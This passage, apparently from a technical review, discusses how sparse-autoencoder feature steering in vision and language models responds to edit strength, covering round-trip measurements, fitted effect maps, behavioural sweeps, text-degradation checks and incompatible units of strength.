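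Many of the failures may be features that did not respond at all. If "monotonic" means that every step raises the reading, a monotonic curve that passes through zero at $\gamma=1$ has the correct sign at every other strength. The 63.1% of curves that were monotonic would then supply nearly all of the correct signs, and the remaining curves would have the correct sign only about 4% of the time. If those remaining curves ran backwards, the average correlation would be about 0.26 instead of 0.71. Constant readings would fit better, because they count as incorrect without lowering the average correlation as much. A feature that is inactive in the decoded image at every strength would produce constant readings.

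Even a perfect rank correlation can't establish proportionality, because it ignores the size of each step. The invented responses below show this for the five values of $\gamma$ that Gu and colleagues used.

| Factor $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the amount added | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Levels off | −2 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
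| Jumps at the end | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Falls at the highest strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

Any curve that always rises scores 1. The curve in the last row loses half its gain at the highest strength and still scores 0.9, so many of the curves behind an average of 0.93 could turn down at the end.

### Steering whole-image features through patches

The second row of results comes from a different kind of edit. Gu and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 4,096 features, on the final whole-image vector. The decoder takes only patch vectors, so changing the whole-image vector would not change the picture. They therefore looked for patch edits that would raise one of the second SAE's features.

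They first calculated the gradient $\mathbf{g}_p$ of the target feature with respect to each patch vector $p$. The dot product $q_{p,k}=\mathbf{g}_p\cdot\mathbf{d}_k$ estimates how much the target rises per unit of patch feature $k$'s direction. They ranked the patch features by this sensitivity multiplied by the feature's activation, kept the top $K$ and combined their directions:

$$\mathbf{v}_p=\sum_{k}q_{p,k}\,\mathbf{d}_k .$$

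They then scaled the edit so that its total length was a fraction $s$ of the combined length of all the patch vectors. If an edit covered 64 of the 256 patches evenly, it would move each by about 2% of a typical patch vector's length at $s=0.01$ and 40% at $s=0.2$.

The experiment never added the whole-image features' own directions, so the better scores for these features don't show that they respond well to those directions. Each edit combined many patch directions, selected using the gradient as useful for that target on that image. The two rows also use different units and ranges of strength.

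As a baseline, Gu and colleagues added the gradient, which they call dense steering, to the same patches with the same total length. They tested both methods on 128 whole-image features, using five bird photographs for each. With the combined SAE directions, the round-trip response rose roughly monotonically up to about $s=0.2$ and then saturated. With the dense gradient, the response began to fall above $s=0.01$ as the decoded images collapsed into large changes of colour and lighting. The response to the SAE directions rose over a range about 20 times as wide and reached a higher peak.

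The response depended on whether the patch features were already active. When Gu and colleagues ranked features by sensitivity alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in all the edited patches. With these features, the response was larger at small strengths than with the main method, but it levelled off sooner. Language-model steering often adds features that are absent from the prompt, so it may resemble this variant more than the main method.

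Side effects on other features also depended on whether the edit pushed the target feature up or down. Gu and colleagues divided the target's change by the average change in the other whole-image features. When they pushed the target up, this ratio was similar at strengths from 0.003 to 0.03 and then fell, because the side effects grew faster than the intended effect. The ratio kept improving with strength when they pushed the target down.

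### Failures of the feature and failures of the decoder

A poor round-trip result can mean either that the model's feature did not respond, or that it responded but the picture did not show the change. To distinguish these cases, Gu and colleagues also measured the whole-image feature right after the last layer, before decoding. The table compares dense steering with the combined directions of 256 patch features.

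| | Dense, $s=0.01$ | Dense, $s=0.03$ | SAE, $s=0.01$ | SAE, $s=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | 140.8 | 422.4 | 140.8 | 422.4 |
| Change in patch vectors after the last layer | 4,164 | 16,025 | 442 | 1,576 |
| Change in target before decoding | 180.9 | 342.5 | 50.7 | 99.8 |
| Change in target after the round trip | 28.7 | −18.5 | 12.6 | 33.9 |
| Mean squared pixel change | 0.0046 | 0.055 | 0.000039 | 0.00033 |

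Dense steering at $s=0.03$ is a clear failure of the second kind. The target feature rose by 342.5 inside the model, nearly twice as much as at the lower strength, but fell below its unedited value in the decoded image. Someone who saw only the image would wrongly conclude that steering had lowered the feature inside the model.

Tripling the strength of the SAE edits multiplied the response before decoding by only 1.97, but the response after the round trip by 2.69. The mean squared pixel change rose 8.5-fold, close to the ninefold rise expected if every pixel's change tripled. Over this range, the final reading was therefore closer to proportional than the reading inside the model. But these are averages at two strengths, which is too few to establish the shape of a curve, and only 25% of the internal response remained after the round trip at the lower strength and 34% at the higher.

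The decoder's training helps explain the collapse. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced this type of decoder, which learns to rebuild images from a fixed vision model's activations, in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They noted that a decoder trained only on the activations of real images may work poorly on activations that deviate from them. Adding random noise during training improved the images decoded from a generative model's imperfect activations, lowering an error score from 4.81 to 4.28, but it also removed fine detail and raised the error for reconstructing real images from 0.49 to 0.57.

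In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) saw visible artefacts in a related decoder when they added a little noise to its input. They attribute this to directions in which the activations of real images hardly vary, so the decoder never learns to ignore them during training. In a toy experiment that supported this explanation, they placed two-dimensional data in a 128-dimensional space, and the decoded points strayed further from the data as they made the decoder more responsive to the unused dimensions. Dense steering is likely to run into this problem because DINOv3's last layer amplified its edits about 30 to 40 times, compared with only three to four times for the SAE edits.

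A decoder can also fail to show a change even when it doesn't collapse. Gu and colleagues used decoders that take only the vision model's final layer. Singh, Zheng and colleagues found in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) that summing the last several layers greatly improves reconstruction, because earlier layers keep more spatial detail. A feature for fine markings on a feather could therefore respond correctly inside the model but barely appear in the picture.

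Gu and colleagues report the reading before decoding only for whole-image features, so for patch features we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from the features and how much from the decoder.

The decoded images do contain some information about patch features. In another test, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a given feature more. For DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs, it chose correctly 73.0% of the time when given examples with high and low activations. Adding decoded images with the feature weakened and strengthened raised this to 74.8%. Accuracy improved in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, though never by more than two percentage points.

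### Feature changes in steered text

Two years earlier, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, made round-trip measurements with text. They added a feature's direction at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while the model continued a short opening such as "Last night", and collected 896 continuations of 32 tokens each. They then passed the texts back through the model to layer 12 and averaged every SAE feature's activation over all the tokens. Subtracting the averages for unsteered continuations gives the steering effect

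$$\mathbf{y}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[\mathbf{f}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[\mathbf{f}],$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ lists the activations of all 16,384 features. One entry of $\mathbf{y}$ is the round-trip response of the feature whose direction they added, and the others are off-target responses.

Adding a feature's direction sometimes made that feature more active in the output, but not always. Steering with a wedding feature raised it by 2.35 on average, though a feature for wedding invitations and venues rose slightly more, by 2.42. Another feature is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years. The ten features that rose most included those for the number two, a space before a number and the last digit of a year, but not the month feature. Similarly, steering with a feature active on the word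 "say" raised one for "hello".

These responses make sense if the feature's direction promotes what usually comes next. After "1st of January", the next token is often part of a year. For a month feature with a positive slope, the same-site reading would still rise linearly while the generated text contained more years instead of more months.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) generalises this distinction with two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score measures how well those tokens match the tokens that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the topic.

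Chalnev and colleagues found other side effects that are harder to interpret. The month feature's largest effect, 4.58, was on a feature that is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear meaning. That feature also rose the most in the "say" example.

### A linear map from directions to effects

Measuring effects this way takes hundreds of continuations per direction, so Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear map to predict them:

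$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{x}M+\mathbf{b}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a steering direction of length one, $M$ is a matrix with a column for each SAE feature, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. The researchers fitted $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to the measured effects of 50,000 directions from a larger SAE at the same layer.

The map is linear in the direction, but it was fitted with only one strength per direction. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each direction until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, measured its effect at that strength, and then fitted the map to the direction at length one. The map can therefore be used to check whether the effect of a mixed direction resembles the mixture of the separate effects, but not whether doubling the strength doubles the effect.

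The map also can't hold all the way down to zero strength, because it would predict an effect equal to the constant $\mathbf{b}$ there, while the true effect is zero. Most entries of $\mathbf{b}$ are close to zero. The large ones, up to about 1 in size, belong mainly to features that are active on a large share of tokens. These large entries seem to capture what steering does to the text regardless of direction.

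Chalnev and colleagues report no prediction error for directions outside the training set, so the evidence for the map's accuracy is indirect. They used it to build better steering vectors, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). To raise feature $j$, they took column $\mathbf{m}_j$ of the matrix, which is the direction with the largest predicted effect on $j$, and subtracted a direction associated with the constant:

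$$\mathbf{s}=\frac{\mathbf{m}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{m}_j\rVert}-\frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\lVert M\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

They tested the vectors on nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. A language model graded each text for topic and for coherence, both on a scale up to 1. The score is the product of the two grades. The table shows the average score over topics on Gemma-2-2B, using the best strength for each.

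| Steering vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| The feature's own direction | 0.129 |
| Difference between average activations on two sets of prompts | 0.217 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 |
| The map solved for the target feature alone | 0.120 |
| The feature's direction after a fixed rotation | 0.312 |

SAE-TS beat the feature's own direction on all nine topics. For London, SAE-TS scored 0.538 and the feature's own direction scored 0.006. So the map had learned something about which directions produce which words, and those directions often differ from the ones in the SAE's decoder.

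The fourth row shows a limit to the map's usefulness. If the map were accurate everywhere, the best vector would be one predicted to raise the target and change nothing else. Chalnev and colleagues calculated the closest such vector with a pseudoinverse, the standard way to invert a map that has no exact inverse, and it did slightly worse than the feature's own direction. The map was useful for finding directions that raise a feature but not for cancelling the predicted side effects, perhaps because it is wrong about those effects or because the inversion amplifies small errors in $M$.

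For the last row, they used the map to find a single rotation that turns SAE directions towards effective steering directions, and applied it to every feature. They subtracted the same constant-related direction as in SAE-TS. This worked nearly as well as SAE-TS, which suggests that the mismatch between the two kinds of direction is partly systematic. But some of the gain in both methods may come from the subtraction. By itself, the subtracted direction raised the coherence grade at moderate strengths, possibly because it filled the text with proper nouns and the grader rated such text higher.

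Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused the published maps and repeated the comparison in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. SAE-TS scored 0.365 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.347 on Gemma-2-9B, while the features' own directions scored 0.140 and 0.227. Their method targets several features at once. It finds features that differ between wanted and unwanted example texts, then adds up the matching columns of the map in proportion to those differences. It scored 0.470 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.398 on Gemma-2-9B.

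Adding up columns relies on the effects of different directions being roughly additive, so the improvement is some evidence that they are. However, Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features, and they report text quality instead of comparing predicted with measured feature changes.

### Feedback through generated text

The image decoder produces a picture in one step, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. After a steered model writes "wedding", it is more likely to write "bride", partly because of the added vector and partly because "wedding" is now in the text.

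This feedback can make the total response nonlinear even when the response at each step is proportional to steering strength. Suppose steering gives each token a chance $p$ of being a wedding word, and that after the first such word the chance rises to 20% for every later token. Over 32 tokens, the expected number of wedding words is 1.2 when $p$ is 1%, 2.1 at 2%, 3.5 at 4% and 5.0 at 8%. Without feedback, the numbers would be 0.3, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.6, roughly doubling each time $p$ doubles. Feedback increases the number of wedding words at each of these values of $p$, but the number grows less than proportionally because stronger steering mostly brings forward a change of topic that would often have happened anyway.

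Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of the words from that of the added vector. They asked models to write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model dealt with one zone, they added a vector for positive or negative feeling. They then removed the vector and asked which zone the model would rather continue in.

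A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, so its choice could depend on the words or on cached results that the steering had altered. To isolate the effect of the words, Berg and Kaiser ran the same text through the model again without steering and compared the choices. In OLMo-2-32B, the preference for the steered zone still rose with the strength used during writing, so the words alone produced part of the effect. With the original cache, the preference generally rose more steeply.

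They also had the model write all the passages without steering and added the vector only while the model processed the finished text. The preference again rose with strength, even though the text was identical. This effect was robust in five of the seven models. The relative sizes of the two effects may not carry over to SAE features, because the vector came from a contrast between positive and negative passages, not from an SAE, and the outcome was a choice instead of a feature activation.

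The round-trip readings of Chalnev and colleagues include only the first kind of effect, because the cache from the steered run no longer exists when they run the SAE on the text. A reading taken during steered generation would include both effects, which can oppose each other. Berg and Kaiser took passages that positive steering had made more cheerful and reprocessed them with the negative vector added, which could reverse the model's preference.

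## How behaviour changes as the strength rises

Most published strength sweeps measure the model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses a request, but don't measure the feature's activation after the edit. Behaviour is an indirect sign of that activation. It can stop changing because every answer already shows it, change because of other features, or disappear because the text becomes incoherent. In all three cases, the feature's activation at the site of the edit could still be rising linearly. Behavioural sweeps therefore can't show whether a feature responds linearly, but they do show how a steered model behaves at each strength.

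### The usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early systematic sweep of steering strengths, followed up the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on the same model. It tested 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine steering factors from −20 to 20. Its method comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which gives strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum activation, so a factor of 5 probably means five times the maximum.

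*Evaluating Feature Steering* found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5, a range it calls the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it. A set of biomedical questions gave a similar range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which the model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse while being steered with a feature for awareness of gender bias. At strength 0, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing is historically a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

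Within the sweet spot, many features changed the behaviour their labels suggest. Raising the strength of an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. But the anti-abortion feature also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. Similarly, the gender-bias feature raised a gender-bias score by 10% but also raised an age-bias score by 13%.

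These figures compare only the two endpoints. The curves between them are noisy because Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question.

The appendix also compares steering with prompting. The model chose anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when the prompt said it "generally" opposed abortion, but 68% of the time when the prompt said it was "strongly" against abortion in all circumstances. A more strongly worded prompt can therefore lower a behavioural score, even without edits to the activations.

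### Three features with different curves

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that steering a feature at one strength isn't enough to check its label. They studied small chat models that use a stock vocabulary when asked open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, tends to bring up consciousness and existence.

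The experiment added unit-length feature directions at layer 20 of Qwen, at every token of the prompt and the answer, with strengths from −1000 to 1000. For comparison, the activations on the prompts had an average length of 1577. The table shows how often the answers contained a disclaimer, such as "as an AI", or a word from a list of philosophical terms.

| Feature's label | Behaviour counted | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
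|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | Philosophical word | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| AI disclaimer | Disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Metaphysical questions | Philosophical word | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The art feature's response is close to monotonic, with a small drop at the highest strength, where 5.6% of the texts had broken down. It isn't linear, since the first increase of 500 in strength adds about 10 percentage points and the next two add 40 and 49. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so a curve that covers most of that range has to flatten at both ends.

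More surprisingly, both adding and subtracting the disclaimer feature's direction made disclaimers rarer, though the feature's label suggests that adding it should produce more. At a strength of 500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead, writing lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At 1000, the model repeated this vocabulary in loops. Disclaimers also peaked at zero strength on eight other prompts.

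If the feature's same-site slope is positive, its own activation was still rising at a strength of 1000, although the disclaimers had disappeared. Even token scores that change linearly could produce the disclaimers' rise and fall, as in the earlier example of "happy" and "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. Perhaps this direction mainly promotes contemplation, and disclaimers just often accompany it, but this is only a guess.

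With the third feature, philosophical words also became slightly more common and then almost disappeared, but they disappeared because the model had mostly stopped writing sentences. At a strength of 1000, 88.9% of the texts were loops of one word or strings of unrelated tokens.

### Is the change of voice real?

Even the disclaimer feature often degrades the text as it changes the voice. At a strength of 500, only 12 of 96 answers avoided repeating five-word phrases and used a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

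Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B their clean example. Subtracting 200 units of its direction made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% of answers, while the text stayed about as varied as usual. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Since every answer used "we", most answers combined it with a disclaimer.

The Gemma curves are also monotonic where the text stayed coherent. From −200 to 200, disclaimers rose from 61.1% to 97.2% and stayed there, while the "we" voice fell from 100% to 0%. Disclaimers dropped only at 400, where the text was very repetitive. This feature is evidence that a label can miss part of what a direction does, but not that the response is non-monotonic.

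To see how common real reversals are, the researchers ran 50 Qwen features through the same five strengths and classified them with a rule fixed in advance. Under this rule, 38 features were monotonic or flat and 11 broke down. One counted as changing to a different coherent behaviour, but its output was just words separated by commas. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature. Because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style, the researchers decline to estimate how common such changes are in general.

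### The same feature on different prompts

A behavioural curve also depends on how common the behaviour was before steering. Qwen's strongest feature for philosophy of mind seemed to have little effect on answers to introspective questions, where the share containing a philosophical word rose only from 93.3% at strength 0 to 95.6% at 1000. This curve is flat because it started near its ceiling. On requests for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre, none of the 45 answers at 500 contained a word from a stricter list, but 25 of 45 did at 1000. This looks like a threshold, although the text at 1000 had only 39% of its usual variety of words.

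Llama-3.1-8B gives a better example of a threshold. Adding up to 5 units of a feature for AI capabilities and encyclopedic science never brought the feature's vocabulary into answers to the same three everyday tasks. At 10 units, that vocabulary appeared in 80% of the recipes, 60% of the engine explanations and 50% of the tyre instructions. The text was still as varied as normal, so breakdown can't explain the jump. There were only ten answers per task and no tests between 5 and 10 units, so the rise may be steep rather than sudden. The model's scores for those words could also have risen steadily as the strength increased, without at first changing which words it wrote.

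### Suppressing three features together

In another test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen simultaneously subtracted three nearly perpendicular directions in Qwen, those for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of the philosophy direction alone left answers to the everyday tasks intact. When they subtracted 500 units of all three, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" where a quantity should be. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of 12 recipes. Five other sets of three features, matched for total length, produced none in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways.

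This result doesn't establish that the three effects fail to add up. The combined vector is 1.91 times as long as each part, so the joint edit moved the activation by 955 units, not 500. The fairer comparison is with 1000 units of the philosophy direction alone, which produced codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint edit. The confidence intervals for these rates overlap slightly. Unlike the additivity tests on fitted sums of effects, this test doesn't measure each feature's separate contribution.

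Length matters even more on Llama. The table shows the results of subtracting directions during the three everyday tasks. "Broken" is the share of answers that a simple automatic check rejected, and word variety is relative to unsteered answers.

| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Length | Broken | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature | 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Three features | 17.9 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
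| Random directions | 17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

At equal length, one feature did about as much damage as three. Comparing 10 units of one feature with 10 units of each of three would have made the combination look unusually damaging. Damage can also set in quickly. In the first two rows, word variety fell from 0.80 to 0.27 when the edit was 1.8 times as long.

In Gemma, by contrast, a combination of three features did more damage than a longer vector made from one of them. Adding 200 units of each feature, for a combined length of 345, broke 58.3% of the answers to everyday tasks, while adding 400 units of the single feature broke 38.9%.

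### Random directions of the same length

Adding random directions tests whether any push of that size would cause the same damage. On Llama, random directions clearly did not, leaving the text almost as varied as normal. On Gemma, random directions of length 345 broke only 1.7% of the answers.

Random directions also damaged Qwen's text, though in a different way, so their contrast with feature edits is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers tried 50 random directions at a strength of 1000, which changed the activation's length and angle about as much as the joint edit did. Placeholder codes appeared in only 6 of 2,400 answers, and half of those were ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets. But word variety fell to 0.65 of normal, the same as for the single philosophy feature, and the automatic check rejected 8.5% of the answers, compared with 4.4% for that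 feature and 4.2% for the joint edit.

These results seem to conflict with the preliminary plateau experiments, in which SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. Those experiments edited an early layer, whereas these edited layers 19 and 20. The features used here were also among the most strongly associated with the vocabulary under study, so they may have unusually large effects.

### Why standard checks miss degraded text

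The automatic check in these experiments, which is typical of steering research, rejects answers that have fewer than 20 characters, repeat a word six times in a row or repeat a character 21 times in a row. An answer that keeps repeating the same few phrases still passes. When the researchers added 500 units of each of Qwen's three features, the check rejected none of the answers to everyday tasks, although their word variety was about a third of normal.

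A second common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that nonsense is surprising. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this check can give the opposite of the intended result, because recycled phrases are easy to predict. The comma-separated text was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text, well under their limit of twice normal, while the disclaimer feature's contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising. A filter based on surprise would therefore keep the comma-separated junk and discard the answers whose voice had changed.

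They also recommend measuring word variety, which is the number of different words in an answer divided by the total. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a string of unrelated words scores as highly varied. Subtracting 1000 units of each of the three Qwen features left variety at 0.95 of normal, while the simple check rejected 30.6% of the texts. The two measures work best together, although nobody has calibrated the limits against human ratings.

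If the model's output breaks down and this goes undetected, the response curve can be distorted upward or downward. For example, a count of philosophical words stays high if the model repeats "consciousness" in every sentence, but drops sharply if it produces strings of unrelated tokens.

### How much strength a feature needs

In their study of refusal, Khan and colleagues reduced each feature's curve to one number. For a feature $i$ with refusal rate $B_i(\alpha)$ at strength $\alpha$, this threshold is

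$$\alpha_i^*=\min\{\alpha : B_i(\alpha)-B_i(0)\ge 0.10\}.$$

The experiment used strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 safety-related prompts. A feature's threshold is the lowest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. If the rate rises from 20% to 26% at strength 2 and to 33% at strength 3, the threshold is recorded as 3, although the true value is between 2 and 3. If the rate never rises by ten points, the threshold is censored, which means we know only that it is above 20.

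The link between crowding and low thresholds varied considerably between models and layers. Crowding here means a feature direction's average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the threshold, with and without the censored features.

| Model and layer | Features | Censored | Correlation, all | Correlation, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
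| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 100 | 11 | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 | 15 | +0.275 | about 0.01 |

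The correlations over all features are the better guide for someone choosing what to steer, because that person doesn't know in advance which features will never respond. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the censored features more than doubles the correlation. In Qwen the pattern is reversed, and the unresponsive features are in the more crowded regions. The researchers excluded layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B because steering there made too much of the text incoherent. Crowding helps somewhat in ranking features, most clearly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but it would be a poor way to set a strength, because regressions to predict the threshold's size explained almost none of its variation.

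The refusal scores also have problems. They came from a keyword search, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that another judge identified in a check of 160 answers. At strength 20 the two agreed only half the time, because the text had often degenerated. The filter for bad text relied on very short answers, long runs of one token and high surprisal, so text that repeated whole phrases could pass.

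One of the study's side results gives some evidence on whether each feature's refusal rate rose in proportion to strength, which the thresholds alone can't show. If it did, the change at strength 1 would determine the threshold. A feature that gained 5 points at strength 1 would reach 10 points at strength 2, and one that gained 2 points would reach 10 at strength 5. The rank correlation between the change at strength 1 and the threshold would then be close to −1, but for the larger SAE on Gemma-2-2B it was −0.339. This is only weak evidence that the responses weren't proportional, because a change of 2 to 5 points represents just two to five prompts, and noise could easily obscure it.

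### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also return to its task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

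A judge model checked the answers for explicit restarts and scored the text before and after each one. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B may recover more often because it is larger, but it also differs in architecture and training, and the researchers added its feature directions at layer 33 although the SAE came from layer 50.

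Recovery seems to need a moderate strength, because too weak a push gives the model nothing to correct and too strong a push leaves it unable to write a coherent correction. McKenzie and colleagues estimated, for each feature, the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Across ten strengths around that level, recovery was most common just below it. The evidence for the exact peak is thin, because the highest recovery rate was 1.0% of about 226 answers, or roughly two answers.

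The added vector stays the same at every token, including after the restart. An SAE reading at the site of the edit would therefore include the same contribution before and after the restart, even though the text had changed subject. Much of the change is in the model's own output, which it takes back as input. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases when given off-topic beginnings, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same prompts. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model having to detect the steering.

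To see how recovery bends a behavioural curve, suppose that without recovery the off-topic share of an answer would rise by 10 percentage points per unit of strength. Suppose recovery halves this share but happens only at middle strengths.

| Strength | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic share without recovery | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Answers that recover | 0% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
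| Average off-topic share | 20% | 38% | 51% | 80% |

The steps, which were all 20 points, become 18, 13 and 29. The curve now seems to level off and then jump, although the edit and the model's initial response haven't changed.

At the measured rate of 3.8%, however, the average at strength 6 would fall only from 60% to about 59%. Such spontaneous recovery is too rare to explain the large bends in the other studies. A suitable prompt could increase its effect, since telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. Recoveries without an explicit restart would add to the effect, but the judge didn't count them.

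### Units of strength

These studies measure strength in different units. Anthropic apparently used multiples of each feature's maximum activation, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used length in the residual stream. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a share of the activation's usual length. They steered GPT-4o with a "toxic persona" feature, which made the model give malicious answers. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

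Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 at the same layer, where activations have length 100. A's maximum activation is 5 and B's is 40. Suppose also that adding either direction, scaled to the same length, produces the same behaviour.

| Length added | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation length | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Multiple of A's maximum | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
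| Multiple of B's maximum | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers showing the behaviour | 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

When each feature is added at twice its maximum activation, A has no effect and B affects 90% of the answers, even though the two respond identically to additions of the same length. If we plotted A's curve in multiples of its maximum and B's in length on the same axes, A would seem to need a strength of 4 and B a strength of 20. To overlay the curves, we have to convert them to one unit, and we can do that only if the studies report the maximum activations and the activation lengths.

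For a single feature with a fixed maximum and reference length, switching between these three units only rescales the horizontal axis, so a straight line stays straight. This doesn't hold if the researcher bases the unit on the response, for example by matching strengths by how much they change the output.

Models can change behaviour at similar strengths when strength is measured as a share of the average activation length on the prompts. Qwen's contemplative voice appeared at a strength of magnitude 500 (32% of that length), Gemma's "we" voice at 200 (26%) and Llama's new vocabulary at 10 (29%).

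The average length depends on which tokens a researcher includes. On Qwen it was 1577 over the prompt tokens and about 840 over the answer tokens, so a strength of 1000 is 63% of the first average and 119% of the second. For Gemma-2-2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give 772 at layer 20, while Khan and colleagues give about 75 at layer 22.

The second figure also makes their thresholds hard to interpret. Their equation adds $\alpha$ times the feature direction, so if the direction has length one, a strength of 3 adds 3 units. But they later write that the activation length scales the force of a given strength, so a strength of 3 at layer 22 could instead add about 225 units. The rankings within one layer are the same under either reading, but readers can't place the thresholds on another study's curve without knowing which is correct.
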